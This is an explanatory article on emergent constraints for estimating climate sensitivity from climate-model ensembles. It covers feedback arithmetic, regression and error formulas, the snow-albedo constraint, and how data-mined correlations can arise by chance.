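# Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity, and the parallel with AI trends

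## What is climate sensitivity, and why is it estimated from models?

Climate sensitivity is how much Earth warms when carbon dioxide (CO2) builds up in the atmosphere. It is usually defined as the eventual rise in average surface temperature if CO2 doubles from its pre-industrial concentration and stays there. Scientists can't run that experiment on the real planet, so they run it on computer models of the climate. The highest model estimates are about three times the lowest.

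An emergent constraint is one way to narrow the spread in climate sensitivity across models. Researchers look for a quantity that instruments can measure today, such as the amount of low cloud over tropical oceans, and that correlates, across models, with the warming each one produces. If the relationship also holds in the real world, researchers can use measurements of real clouds to help estimate real warming. Climate scientists have proposed many such constraints since the mid-2000s, and a good number have held up badly. People who forecast the behaviour of AI systems also have a set of existing models and want to predict a future system that nobody can examine yet, so the climate scientists' experience may be useful to them.

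### Forcing, feedback and the arithmetic of warming

Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre and, in a steady climate, radiates the same amount to space as heat. A forcing (F) is the change that an outside factor makes to this balance, excluding the effect of the resulting surface warming. The latest report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, estimates the forcing from doubled CO2 at 3.93 ± 0.47 watts per square metre, which is less than 2 per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021, in the chapter *The Earth’s Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*).

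With less heat escaping, the surface warms, and a warmer planet radiates more. The feedback parameter (λ) is the number of extra watts per square metre that Earth sheds for each degree of warming. If ΔT is the warming so far and N is the imbalance that remains, then

N = F − λΔT

Warming stops when N reaches zero. The warming at that point, for doubled CO2, is the equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS):

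ECS = F/λ

Forster and colleagues write the feedback parameter with the opposite sign, so their central estimate of −1.16 corresponds to a λ of 1.16. Their definition of ECS leaves out the melting of the ice sheets, which can take millennia, and any CO2 that the warming releases.

If a warmer surface did nothing except radiate more heat, doubled CO2 would warm Earth by roughly 1 °C. The rest comes from feedbacks, which are changes that warming brings about and that alter the energy balance in turn. Warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas. Melting snow and ice uncover darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight. Feedbacks like these amplify the warming, and in the formula they show up as a smaller λ. (The vocabulary is a little unfortunate: the stronger the amplifying feedbacks, the lower the "feedback parameter".)

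Clouds make climate sensitivity hard to estimate. They cool Earth by reflecting about 47 watts per square metre of sunlight, and they warm it by trapping about 28 watts per square metre of heat. Both effects are much larger than the 3.9 watts per square metre of forcing from doubled CO2. If warming thinned the clouds enough to cut their reflection by 4 per cent, Earth would absorb nearly 2 more watts per square metre, about half the forcing from a doubling. The cloud feedback is the effect of such changes on Earth's energy balance for each degree of warming. Forster and colleagues estimate it at 0.42 watts per square metre per degree, with a very likely range from −0.10 to 0.94. They are confident that clouds amplify warming overall, but much less sure by how much.

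That uncertainty matters because λ is in the denominator. If F is 3.9, a λ of 1.3 gives an ECS of 3.0 °C, and a λ of 0.8 gives 4.9 °C. That difference of 0.5 in λ is about half the width of the IPCC's range for clouds alone, so a modest disagreement about clouds leads to a large one about warming. The effect is also lopsided, since raising λ from 1.3 to 1.8 lowers ECS only to 2.2 °C. When Forster and colleagues put their uncertainties for forcing and feedback through the formula, with no other evidence, they got a median of 3.4 °C and a very likely range from 2.1 to 7.7 °C. The feedback parameter contributed about three times as much to that range as the forcing did.

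ECS describes a world that has finished warming, which takes many centuries. For shorter horizons climate scientists use the transient climate response (TCR): the warming at the moment CO2 doubles in a simulation where it rises by 1 per cent a year, which happens around year 70. TCR is always lower than ECS, because at that point the ocean is still soaking up heat. A simple approximation adds a term for this uptake, κ, to the denominator:

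TCR ≈ F/(λ + κ)

The average κ across models is about 0.84. With that value, a model with a λ of 1.3 and an ECS of 3.0 °C has a TCR of 1.8 °C, and one with a λ of 0.8 has a TCR of 2.4 °C. Two models that end up almost 2 °C apart at equilibrium would differ by only about 0.6 °C after seventy years, which makes it hard to infer equilibrium warming from the early decades.

### What a climate model is, and why models differ

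A climate model is a program that divides the atmosphere and ocean into boxes and calculates how air, water and heat move between them at each step of simulated time. Much of the code solves well-established physical equations, such as those for fluid motion. The review *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the atmosphere alone takes about four million boxes, with around ten quantities to track in each.

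The boxes are still large, with a grid spacing of 100 to 500 km in the 44 recent models that Zehrung, King and colleagues (2025) compared in *Standardising the "Gregory method" for calculating equilibrium climate sensitivity*. An ordinary fair-weather cloud is perhaps a kilometre across, and the mixing and droplet formation that control how it develops happen at even smaller scales. A model with boxes that size cannot compute these processes directly, so its builders write a rule, known as a parameterization, that estimates the net effect of all the clouds in a box from quantities the model does compute, such as average temperature and humidity. Often such a rule cannot be derived from first principles, and several different rules are defensible.

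Suppose one group makes cloud cover depend on humidity alone, while another also includes how readily air near the surface mixes with the drier air above. Each group adjusts its rule until the simulated clouds look like today's satellite pictures, so both models simulate the present climate reasonably well. In a world three degrees warmer, humidity and mixing have changed by different amounts, and the two rules produce different clouds. Nobody could have told from the match to today's climate which rule to trust. Forster and colleagues make a similar point about the global energy balance. Some groups calibrate their models to satellite measurements of it, so agreement with those measurements does not necessarily mean a model is accurate.

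Researchers deal with this by running many models through the same experiment. Together the models form an ensemble, of which there are two main sorts. A multi-model ensemble collects models from different institutions, with different equations for the unresolved processes. The best-known ones come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which has set common experiments with common inputs for four decades, as its leaders explain in *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). Each generation of CMIP, such as CMIP3, CMIP5 or CMIP6, has its own ensemble, typically of 10 to 40 models.

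The alternative is to run one model many times with different settings for its uncertain constants. Such a perturbed-parameter ensemble can have far more members, but they all share one set of equations, so a pattern across the whole ensemble may be peculiar to that model. For example, in an ensemble that the UK Met Office built from its HadCM3 model, sensitivity correlated strongly with the part of the cloud feedback that acts on outgoing heat, but this correlation was absent in multi-model ensembles. Williamson and colleagues therefore consider constraints from multi-model ensembles more believable, and most published constraints come from such ensembles.

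### Reading sensitivity off a 150-year run

Even in a model, ECS is hard to calculate directly, because a full climate model takes thousands of simulated years to settle after a change in CO2. Few groups can spare the computing time, so most published values come from a shortcut that Jonathan Gregory and colleagues introduced in 2004.

Modellers abruptly quadruple CO2, which gives a stronger signal than doubling it, and run the model for 150 years. For each year they plot the remaining imbalance N against the warming ΔT, both relative to a control run with pre-industrial CO2. As the model warms, the points move down and to the right. The energy-balance equation above describes a straight line on this plot, so they fit a line to the points. Its height at zero warming is the forcing, its downward slope is λ, and the point where it reaches N = 0 gives the warming at which the model would settle.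 They halve the forcing and the warming to get the values for a doubling. For example, a line that starts at 7.8 watts and falls by 1.3 watts per degree would reach zero at 6.0 °C, so the model's reported ECS would be 3.0 °C.

This "Gregory regression" gives an effective sensitivity, which approximates the equilibrium value. Halving the result assumes that quadrupling CO2 exerts exactly twice the forcing of doubling it, which is only roughly true. More importantly, the points do not quite follow a straight line. As warming spreads over centuries to places such as the Southern Ocean, the feedbacks become more amplifying, so the true path flattens and reaches zero at a higher level of warming. The size of the error depends on the comparison. Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, cite an estimate that the regression gives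 a value 6 per cent too low, a net error in which the changing feedbacks and the use of quadrupled CO2 partly offset each other. Williamson and colleagues cite very long simulations in which the true equilibrium value was higher by a median of 17 per cent.

A model's estimated ECS also depends somewhat on how the data are handled. Zehrung and colleagues tried 32 ways of preparing the data and fitting the line. The overall range across models hardly changed, but the estimates for some individual models changed more. A rough treatment of grid-box areas could lower a model's ECS by 11 per cent, and a different line-fitting method could lower it by up to 24 per cent. The sensitivities that researchers try to predict with emergent constraints are therefore themselves estimates, and differences of a tenth of a degree between two models mean little.

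### From Charney to CMIP7

In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, relying mainly on an early three-dimensional model of the atmosphere, put ECS between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. The IPCC gave the same range in 2013. By then the CMIP5 models ranged from 2.1 to 4.7 °C. The next generation, CMIP6, was more detailed but had a wider range, from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, because more realistic detail in the clouds introduced new ways for the models to differ. Meehl, Senior and colleagues report in *Context for interpreting equilibrium climate sensitivity and transient climate response* that this is the widest spread of any generation since the 1990s.

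The IPCC's 2021 report narrowed its likely range to 2.5–4 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C and a very likely range of 2–5 °C. It could do so because it combined evidence from physical processes, recorded warming, ancient climates and emergent constraints, where it had previously relied mainly on the models' own sensitivities. The IPCC calls a range "likely" when it judges that the true value has at least a 66 per cent chance of lying inside it. A CMIP range, by contrast, runs from the lowest to the highest sensitivity among the models that institutions happened to submit, and has no probability attached.

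A new generation, CMIP7, is under way, and more than 30 modelling centres expect to take part. Dingley and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that CMIP was recommending that most of the priority data be published by the end of the year. In September, Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026) still listed initial results from the new scenarios as due later in the year, so CMIP6 remains the latest full ensemble. The next IPCC report is being drafted, and as of May governments had not agreed when it should appear.

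UKESM's *Using Model Outputs*, a page from the British modelling programme, lists a model planned for CMIP7 whose builders have chosen its settings to keep its climate sensitivity below 4 °C, inside the IPCC's likely range. That is sensible if the aim is realistic projections. But if many groups did the same, a narrower CMIP7 range would partly reflect the IPCC's 2021 judgement, so it would not count as fresh evidence.

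### One Earth, and a few dozen models

Weather forecasters can determine which models are best in a way that climate scientists cannot. When several models predict a hurricane's track, forecasters can check which came closest once the hurricane arrives. After enough storms, they know which parameterizations work and can revise the models accordingly. Williamson and colleagues credit roughly this process with the great improvement in forecasting over seven decades.

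But there is only one Earth to observe, and its CO2 level is about 50 per cent above pre-industrial, so the doubling in the definition has not happened yet. Even after a doubling, the ocean would take centuries to adjust fully. Past warming is also hard to interpret, because pollution particles have offset an uncertain part of the greenhouse forcing over the past century. Anyone choosing today between a model with a sensitivity of 2.5 °C and one with 5 °C must therefore do so before the result can be observed.

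Researchers use emergent constraints to try to get around this by comparing the models with one another, so they draw conclusions from a scatter plot with a few dozen points at most. Three statistics come up constantly in that work.

The correlation, r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line across the models. It runs from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1. In CMIP5 and CMIP6, for example, models with a larger CO2 forcing tend to have a larger λ, with a correlation of about 0.58.

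R² is the share of the variance in one quantity that a straight-line fit to another accounts for. With a single predictor, it equals the square of the correlation coefficient r. In the forcing example R² is 0.34, so the fit to forcing accounts for about a third of the variance in λ. A high R² does not show that one quantity causes the other.

The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least as strong as the one observed, in either direction, if the two quantities were unrelated. It depends on the number of models. A correlation of 0.5 has a p-value of about 0.14 across 10 models and about 0.005 across 30. The standard calculation treats every model as independent, but modelling groups share code, so Schlund and colleagues warn that the p-values they report may be too low.

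## How does a correlation across models become a range for the real climate?

The correlation can be shown on a chart with one point for each climate model. A point's horizontal position is the model's value for the present-day quantity, and its height is the model's climate sensitivity. If the points lie close to a line, anyone with a real measurement of that quantity can find its value on the horizontal axis, go up to the line and read off an estimate of the real sensitivity. The rest of the method is mostly accounting for errors, which determines whether the estimate is useful.

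The horizontal axis shows the observable, x, and the vertical axis shows the response, y. The pattern across the models is an emergent relationship, which Williamson and colleagues write as y = f(x) + ε, where f is usually a straight line and ε is a model's departure from it. The relationship is called "emergent" because it can't be found in a single model, which supplies only one point. Adding a real measurement of x turns the relationship into an emergent constraint, which is a claim about Earth rather than just the models.

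Schlund and colleagues trace the approach to two early papers. *Constraints on future changes in climate and the hydrologic cycle* (Allen and Ingram, 2002) argued that some basic properties of the climate should change slowly, if at all, as the planet warms, unless there is an abrupt change in, say, the ocean circulation. One such property is how heat flow into the deep ocean depends on recent changes at the surface. If they are right, researchers can measure a property today and expect it to keep governing the climate later. *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback* (Hall and Qu, 2006) plotted a present-day quantity against a future one across 17 models and found a nearly perfect line. This remains the best-established emergent constraint.

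### The calculation, step by step

Researchers first choose x and y. They should have a physical reason for linking the two before they look at any correlation, since anyone who tries enough pairs will find some strong correlations by chance.

Next, researchers find x and y for every model. For y, this may just mean looking up a published sensitivity. For x, they have to reproduce the measurement inside the model, using the same region, months and, as far as possible, years. Schlund and colleagues took x from each model's simulation of the recent past. In CMIP5 those simulations stop in 2005, so the team filled in the years to 2014 from a scenario of future emissions. The scenarios hardly differ that early, so the choice shouldn't matter much. Where the observations have gaps, researchers can leave out the same places and dates from the model output.

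Then they fit the line. Schlund and colleagues, like most people in the field, use ordinary least squares, which picks the intercept a and slope b that make the squared vertical distances from the points to the line add up to as little as possible:

ŷ = a + bx

b = Σ(xₘ − x̄)(yₘ − ȳ) / Σ(xₘ − x̄)²

a = ȳ − bx̄

Here xₘ and yₘ are the values for model m, a bar marks an average over all the models, Σ is a sum over the models, and ŷ is the height of the line at x.

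The models will not sit exactly on the line. Their typical distance from it is the standard error, s:

s² = Σ(yₘ − ŷₘ)² / (M − 2)

M is the number of models. The divisor is M − 2 because the fit estimates two numbers, a and b, from the same models. With only two models, the line would pass through both points, and there would be no way to estimate the scatter.

If the real x were known exactly, the estimate of the real y would be the height of the line at that x. The error on it, which this section will call E, is larger than s:

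E² = s² × [1 + 1/M + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xₘ − x̄)²]

The 1 in the brackets stands for the scatter of the models around the line. Even a perfectly known line would miss a typical model by about s. Anyone using the formula assumes that Earth behaves like one more model from the same collection, so the line would miss it by about as much. The second term, 1/M, covers uncertainty in the height of the line and shrinks as the number of models grows. The last term covers uncertainty in the slope. It is zero at the average x and grows with distance from it, because an error in the slope has a larger effect further out.

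The real x is not known exactly, so the measurement error has to go in as well. Schlund and colleagues do this with two bell curves. The first, P(y|x), gives the probability of each y if the true observable is x. Its centre is ŷ and its standard deviation is E:

P(y|x) = exp[−(y − ŷ)² / 2E²] / √(2πE²)

The second, P(x|x₀), gives the probability of each true x when the instruments have reported x₀. It has the same shape, with its centre at x₀ and the measurement error u as its standard deviation. To combine them, Schlund and colleagues take every possible true x, weight its curve for y by how probable that x is, and add up the results:

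P(y|x₀) = ∫ P(y|x) P(x|x₀) dx

The result is a probability distribution for the real climate's response. The reported range is the middle 66 per cent, from the 17th to the 83rd percentile, which matches the IPCC's "likely" range.

The second bell curve treats the measurement error as if it were the probability of the true x, which assumes that every value of x was equally plausible before the measurement. Because x and y are related by a line, this also assumes that every value of y was equally plausible. Schlund and colleagues note that a sensitivity of 8 °C then counts as no less likely than 4 °C if both fit the measurement equally well. They accept this for simplicity, because they aimed to compare two generations of models, and say that a more careful starting assumption would lower the ranges somewhat.

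For rough work there is no need to do the integral. Williamson and colleagues give a formula for the case where all the errors follow bell curves, in which the squared errors simply add:

total error² = E² + b²u²

The slope appears because it converts an error in x into an error in y. If the line is steep, a small error in measuring x produces a large error in the estimate of y.

### Six imaginary models

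An example small enough to check by hand shows what the formulas do. Suppose six models have observables of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in some unit, and instruments measure the real value as 4.0 ± 0.5. Each model's response is its sensitivity in degrees.

In the first version, the y values are 2.2, 2.4, 3.3, 3.5, 4.4 and 4.6, rising steadily with x. The average x is 3.5 and the average y is 3.4. In the slope formula, the sum of products in the numerator is 9.1 and the sum of squares in the denominator is 17.5, so the slope b is 0.52 and the intercept a is 1.58. At x = 4, the line's height is 1.58 + 0.52 × 4 = 3.66.

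The squared distances from the line add up to 0.168, and dividing by 4 gives an s² of 0.042. The bracket in the formula for E² is 1 + 0.167 + 0.014 = 1.181, so E² is 0.050. The measurement adds 0.52² × 0.5² = 0.068. The total, rounded only at the end, is 0.117. Its square root gives a standard deviation of 0.34, compared with 0.99 across the six models without the measurement.

In the second version the responses are 3.0, 2.2, 4.0, 2.8, 4.6 and 3.8. They still tend to rise with x, but unevenly, and the same arithmetic gives a very different result.

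| | Tight relationship | Loose relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, r | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Slope, b | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Scatter around the line, s | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Prediction error, E | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Error from the measurement, b × u | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Estimate of the real y | 3.66 | 3.54 |
| Standard deviation before | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Standard deviation after | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| 66 per cent range | 3.3 to 4.0 | 2.7 to 4.4 |

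Here a correlation of 0.60, which would be respectable in many sciences, reduces the standard deviation only from 0.89 to 0.87. This is partly because there are only six models, but a correlation of 0.60 would remain a weak constraint even with many more. With a very large ensemble and a perfect measurement, the remaining standard deviation is √(1 − r²) times the original, which is 80 per cent when r is 0.60. Halving the spread requires an r of about 0.87.

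A better instrument would also help the tight version more than the loose one. In the tight version, the measurement contributes more error than the models do, and halving u would reduce the total from 0.34 to 0.26. Nearly all the error in the loose version is scatter among the models, so even a perfect instrument would only reduce the total to 0.86.

The loose relationship gives 3.54, which is closer to the ensemble average of 3.4 than the tight one's 3.66, because a weak correlation flattens the line. With no correlation, the line would be level and the "constrained" estimate would be the average of the models. So when a constraint gives a central value near the ensemble mean, this may be good evidence that the models are right on average, or it may be a sign that x carries almost no information, and we need the error bar to tell which.

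E also depends on how far the observation lies from the models. If the instruments had measured 8 instead of 4, beyond all six models, E in the tight version would rise from 0.22 to 0.31. That increase allows for error in the line's slope, but not for a bend somewhere past the last model, which no formula based on these six points could account for.

Schlund and colleagues also test whether a correlation might be zero in truth. They compute

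t = r√(M − 2) / √(1 − r²)

and convert t into a p-value. For the tight version t is 10.6 and the p-value is about 0.0005. For the loose one they are 1.5 and 0.20, so even unrelated numbers would do as well one time in five.

All these error bars reflect only the errors included in the calculation. For instance, Schlund and colleagues use one set of observations for each constraint, as the original studies did. They expect this to make the error bars too narrow, because a different satellite product might give a different x.

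### Spring snow as a rehearsal for warming

The snow-albedo feedback is the extra warming that occurs when melting snow uncovers darker ground (albedo is the share of sunlight that a surface reflects). In the models that Hall and Qu examined, the strongest feedback was about three times the weakest.

They first split the feedback into parts to find where the models disagreed. Its strength is the product of three factors: the incoming sunlight, how much the planet's albedo as seen from space changes when the surface albedo changes, and how much the surface albedo changes per degree of warming. The incoming sunlight is the same in every model. Most of the models also agreed to within 10 per cent that a given change at the surface produces a change about half as large at the top of the atmosphere. Nearly all the disagreement was therefore in the third factor, the surface albedo lost per degree.

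Scientists can measure that factor in spring. Between April and May the northern continents warm quickly, snow retreats and the land darkens. Hall and Qu's x was the average drop in albedo between the two months, over land north of 30°N, divided by the rise in temperature. Their y was the drop in April albedo from the 20th century to the 22nd in the same models, divided by the rise in April temperature. They chose spring because there is still a lot of snow and already a lot of sun, so melting has a large effect.

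Across the 17 models, x accounted for 92 per cent of the variance in y (a correlation of 0.96). The slope was also close to one, which is at least as impressive. Most proposed constraints link two different quantities in different units, so theory may give little guidance on the slope. Here x and y are the same quantity measured over two periods. If the idea is right, a model that loses 1 per cent of albedo per degree in spring should lose about 1 per cent per degree under global warming. Two unrelated quantities might correlate by chance, but there would be no reason to expect a slope of one.

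Why should a change that takes a month predict one that takes a century? Hall and Qu's explanation is that snow responds to temperature fast enough for the snow cover to keep pace in both cases. Snow on a hillside melts when the air above it is warm, whatever made it warm. Williamson and colleagues put this reasoning into a formula. Take a quantity that, after a sudden push, settles toward its new level over a characteristic time τ. Push it back and forth in a regular cycle, and compare the size of its swings, per unit of push, with the change it would eventually make if the push were permanent. The eventual response is larger by a factor of

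√(1 + ω²τ²)

where ω is 2π divided by the length of the cycle. For the seasons, ω is about 6.3 per year. If τ is a week, the factor is 1.01, so the seasonal response is practically the full response. If τ is two years, the factor is 12.6, and the seasons reveal only a small part of what will happen in the end. Two models with the same seasonal swing could then have quite different long-term responses, if their values of τ differed. The formula describes an idealised system with a single τ, which no real landscape is, but it does explain why snow is such a favourable case and why a slow quantity, such as the carbon stored in forests, is harder.

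Hall and Qu combined about 20 years of satellite albedo measurements with temperatures from a reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather that blends observations with a forecasting model). Three of the 17 models came very close to the observed range. Eleven had a feedback that was clearly too weak, and three had one that was too strong, though by no more than 20 per cent. The error bar on the observations covered only the statistical error from the short record. The satellites measured reflection in a single visible channel, and converting that to all sunlight could introduce an error that was hard to quantify. But for the models with the weakest feedback to be right, the satellites would have had to exaggerate the April-to-May drop in albedo by a factor of two, which seemed improbable.

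They wanted to show modellers what to fix, and did not compute a probability range of the kind described above. They argued that because x and y were so closely tied, correcting the spring snow in the models would make the projections converge too.

### How the snow constraint fared on newer models

The 17 models belonged to CMIP3. In 25 models of the next generation, CMIP5, the correlation was weaker but still strong, at 0.86, with a slope of 1.11, statistically indistinguishable from one. By the √(1 − r²) rule, a correlation of 0.96 leaves 28 per cent of the spread and one of 0.86 leaves 51 per cent. The two correlations are not fully comparable, because the later calculation used different periods. Newer satellite measurements put the real spring value at 0.87 per cent of albedo lost per degree, with bounds of 0.78 and 0.96. On the CMIP5 line, that corresponds to about 0.92 per cent per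 degree under warming, with a range of 0.82 to 1.02 from measurement error alone.

*Assessing Prior Emergent Constraints on Surface Albedo Feedback in CMIP6* (Thackeray, Hall and colleagues, 2021) found the relationship "equally strong" in CMIP6 as in earlier generations. This was an out-of-sample test, meaning a check on models that nobody had used to find the relationship. The test was not fully independent because, as Williamson and colleagues point out, modelling centres reuse code from one generation to the next. Even so, a fluke would be unlikely to survive two new ensembles. In *Progressing Emergent Constraints on Future Climate Change* (2019), Hall, Cox and colleagues name a verified mechanism as one of the main signs that a correlation should count as a confirmed constraint, and Williamson and colleagues report that they also encourage out-of-sample testing. The snow constraint has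 both a verified mechanism and out-of-sample support. ESMValTool, an open-source program for evaluating climate models, includes a ready-made recipe for repeating the calculation, *Emergent constraint on snow-albedo effect*.

Hall and Qu's practical hope has not come true, however. Thackeray and colleagues found that the models' spread in spring snow feedback was largely unchanged from CMIP5 to CMIP6. Many models had improved somewhat, but a few outliers with poor snow cover or surface albedo kept the range wide. One source of the spread is the albedo of snow-covered land, which in CMIP5 ran from 0.39 in one model to 0.75 in another, probably because the models differ in how much of the snow their trees and shrubs hide. If a model's snow-covered land is too dark, it loses little brightness when the snow melts, whatever the cause. This helps explain why the correlation is so high, because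 the same flaw shifts x and y in the same direction.

Sea ice provides a constraint similar to the one from snow, because it also melts every summer. A model's summer loss of reflectivity predicts its feedback from ice loss under warming. Thackeray and colleagues found this relationship in CMIP6 too, but slightly weaker. Williamson and colleagues describe a more basic limit, which is that the correlation breaks down later this century, when most models have no summer ice left in the Arctic and the yearly melt can no longer serve as a guide to further ice loss. Thackeray and Hall (2024) also report that the relationship improved when they removed models whose present-day summer ice was unrealistically thin.

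### One feedback is not climate sensitivity

The snow constraint is good evidence that the method can work for a single fast process with an obvious yearly counterpart. It is sometimes cited as proof that the method works, but it provides very little evidence about whether the method works for ECS.

The feedback from northern snow is small on a global scale. In CMIP5 it ranged from 0.03 to 0.16 watts per square metre per degree. With all else equal, moving from the weakest snow feedback to the strongest would lower λ by 0.13, which would raise ECS from 3.0 to 3.3 °C in a model that started with a λ of 1.3. Williamson and colleagues cite a range of −0.36 to 1.17 for the cloud feedback in CMIP6, which is about twelve times as wide. Even a perfect measurement of the snow feedback would therefore leave almost all of the uncertainty in ECS.

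CMIP6 models were on average more sensitive than their predecessors, but Thackeray and colleagues found that the combined feedback from northern snow and sea ice was about the same as before, at 0.25 ± 0.05 watts per square metre per degree, so sensitivity had risen for other reasons. Snow still matters regionally, because it accounts for a significant part of the disagreement about how much the northern continents will warm this century.

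ECS is much harder to constrain this way. It depends on the combined effect of every climate feedback, and no seasonal or year-to-year change involves all of them on a smaller scale. Anyone proposing a constraint on ECS has to argue that one observable captures the process that makes models differ most, and that the other processes add only scatter.

### What a usable constraint needs

Williamson and colleagues set out the conditions that an emergent constraint should ideally meet. Several follow directly from the formulas, but the rest can't be checked with a formula.

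1. The models must differ widely in x, compared with the error in the real measurement. If u in the tight toy example were as large as the models' own spread in x, which is 1.87, the final standard deviation would be 1.00 and the measurement would have achieved nothing. Williamson and colleagues mention a proposed constraint on the global cloud feedback that suffers from this problem. It uses the way clouds vary from year to year, and the observational uncertainty in that quantity is large relative to the differences between models.

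2. Each model's own x must be well determined. A short simulation contains random weather, which shifts the points sideways and makes the fitted slope too shallow. If a fifth of the variance in x is noise, the slope will tend to come out a fifth too small. Averaging several runs of the same model reduces the problem.

3. The measured x should lie well inside the range of the models, so that nobody has to extend the line into territory where there are no points.

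4. The models must also differ widely in y, compared with the uncertainty in each model's y. For ECS that uncertainty includes the errors of the 150-year regression. Conditions 1 and 4 together make for an odd situation, in which the method needs models to be wrong in different ways. If they all agreed, there would be no line to fit.

5. There should be a physical explanation for the relationship, preferably a simplified theory that predicts its form and rests on assumptions that someone can test separately. The snow constraint comes close to this ideal, since the explanation leads one to expect a slope near one.

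6. All the models should follow roughly the same relationship. This can fail when only some of them include a process that affects y. Plant growth, for example, depends on nitrogen, so if half the models in an ensemble simulate the nitrogen cycle and half do not, a single line is unlikely to suit both groups when the response is the carbon stored on land.

7. There should be many models, and they should be independent. Two versions of one model at different resolutions supply two points on the chart but perhaps not much more information than one. Some researchers therefore keep only one model from each centre, although Williamson and colleagues note that even this may overstate the number of truly separate models.

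8. The real climate must follow the relationship too. The correlation cannot establish this, however high it is. Suppose all six toy models left out a process that adds one degree to the real response. Correcting them would add 1 to every y and move the estimate from 3.66 to 4.66, while the slope, the correlation and the error bar stayed exactly as they were.

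## How many strong correlations would chance produce?

Researchers working with a real ensemble have to choose the observable, which was given in the last section's example of six imaginary models. A climate model produces dozens of variables, and researchers can average each one over any region, season or height in the atmosphere. That gives tens of thousands of candidates for x. With only a few dozen models to test them on, some candidates will correlate strongly with climate sensitivity by chance.

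### What a correlation of 0.7 is worth

The t statistic from the last section, t = r√(M − 2) / √(1 − r²), gives a first estimate of how many strong correlations chance would produce. For a correlation of 0.7, t is 2.8 with 10 models and 5.0 with 28. If x and y are unrelated, a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, occurs about once in 41 tries with 10 models and about once in 30,000 tries with 28.

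The probability of one in 30,000 is for a single candidate. The table shows how many strong correlations to expect by chance among 41,741 candidates, the number that one team searched in 2014.

| Independent models | t for a correlation of 0.7 | Probability of a correlation beyond ±0.7 | Expected number among 41,741 unrelated candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.4% | about 1,010 |
| 16 | 3.7 | 0.25% | about 106 |
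| 20 | 4.2 | 0.059% | about 25 |
| 24 | 4.6 | 0.014% | about 6 |
| 28 | 5.0 | 0.0034% | 1.4 |

With 28 independent models, a search this size should turn up one or two strong correlations by chance, and with 10 models it should turn up about a thousand. Even going from 28 models to 24 quadruples the expected number.

The simplest correction is to divide the usual 5 per cent threshold by the number of candidates. With 28 models, the correlation needed then rises from 0.37 to about 0.78. With 10 models it is about 0.98, so even a correlation of 0.96, like the one Hall and Qu found for snow, would fall short.

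Williamson and colleagues illustrate the problem with an ensemble of random numbers. Each "model" is a list of 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve, which stand for 100 output variables. The team calculated the correlation across models for each of the 4,950 pairs of variables. The variables are unrelated, yet many pairs correlate strongly in small ensembles. By the t formula, about 930 pairs should have correlations above 0.7 when there are five models. With 30 models there should usually be none above 0.7, although about 140 would still exceed 0.4. Adding more variables does not change the fraction of pairs that correlate strongly, but it does increase their number, so a researcher looking for a constraint is more likely to find at least one.

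Williamson and colleagues call this a worst case because physics connects real climate variables. Those connections make some correlations meaningful, but also make it harder to work out how many to expect by chance.

### A search through 41,741 candidates

Caldwell, Bretherton and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical significance of climate sensitivity predictors obtained by data mining*, automated the search for constraints on ECS. They took 48 variables from 28 CMIP5 models and computed the long-term average, the year-to-year variability and the size of the seasonal cycle for many latitude bands, seasons and heights. This gave them 41,741 "fields", each with one value per model. They then correlated every field with the models' sensitivities and counted the correlations beyond ±0.7.

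They replaced the 28 sensitivities with random numbers, counted the strong correlations again, and repeated this 1,000 times to find out what chance would produce. They left the climate data unchanged because the fields are correlated with each other. A model that is too warm at one height in the tropics is probably too warm at the next height, so a random list of sensitivities that matches one field will match its neighbours too.

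Overlap between fields does not change the average number of chance correlations, but it makes them occur in clusters. Suppose the 41,741 fields were really 400 groups of about 100 near-copies. With 28 independent models, a random list would match none of the groups about 99 times in 100. The rest of the time, it would usually correlate strongly with about 100 fields at once, so the average would still be 1.4. A count of 50 strong correlations would look overwhelming to someone who assumed the fields were independent, but a chance match with a single group could produce about twice that many.

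The real sensitivities produced more strong correlations than 95 per cent of the random lists did. At face value, this meant that at least some of the strongest correlations reflected real physics.

Caldwell and colleagues then showed why that conclusion was wrong. They first checked the overlap by repeatedly deleting one of the two most similar fields. The number of strong correlations fell, as expected, but stayed above the range that chance would produce. So overlap made the count fairly arbitrary but didn't explain the excess.

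The related models did explain it. If two of the 28 models are closely related, they have similar climates and similar sensitivities, so they sit close together on every scatter plot and act almost as a single point. But when the team replaced the sensitivities with random numbers, each related model got its own unrelated number. A field then had to match 28 separate values by luck, rather than the smaller number in the real data. This made strong correlations less likely in the randomized data, so the real count looked more impressive than it was.

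They saw this by deleting the most closely related models one at a time. The number of strong correlations with the real sensitivities hardly changed until they had deleted at least four models, which suggested that the 28 models were equivalent to about 24 independent ones. With 24 models, the real count roughly equaled the 95th percentile of the random counts, so the evidence was already borderline.

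For a more careful test, they replaced the models with "meta-models", which are independent combinations of models. If models A and B are nearly identical, for example, one combination is their sum, which holds nearly everything the two have in common, and another is their difference, which holds very little and can be dropped. The team built the meta-models from the pattern of correlations among all 28 models and applied the same combinations to the fields and the sensitivities. Then they repeated the comparison with random numbers. They ran the test for every reasonable number of independent models, and each time the count of strong correlations was below the 95th percentile for random data, so chance could explain all 41,741 relationships.

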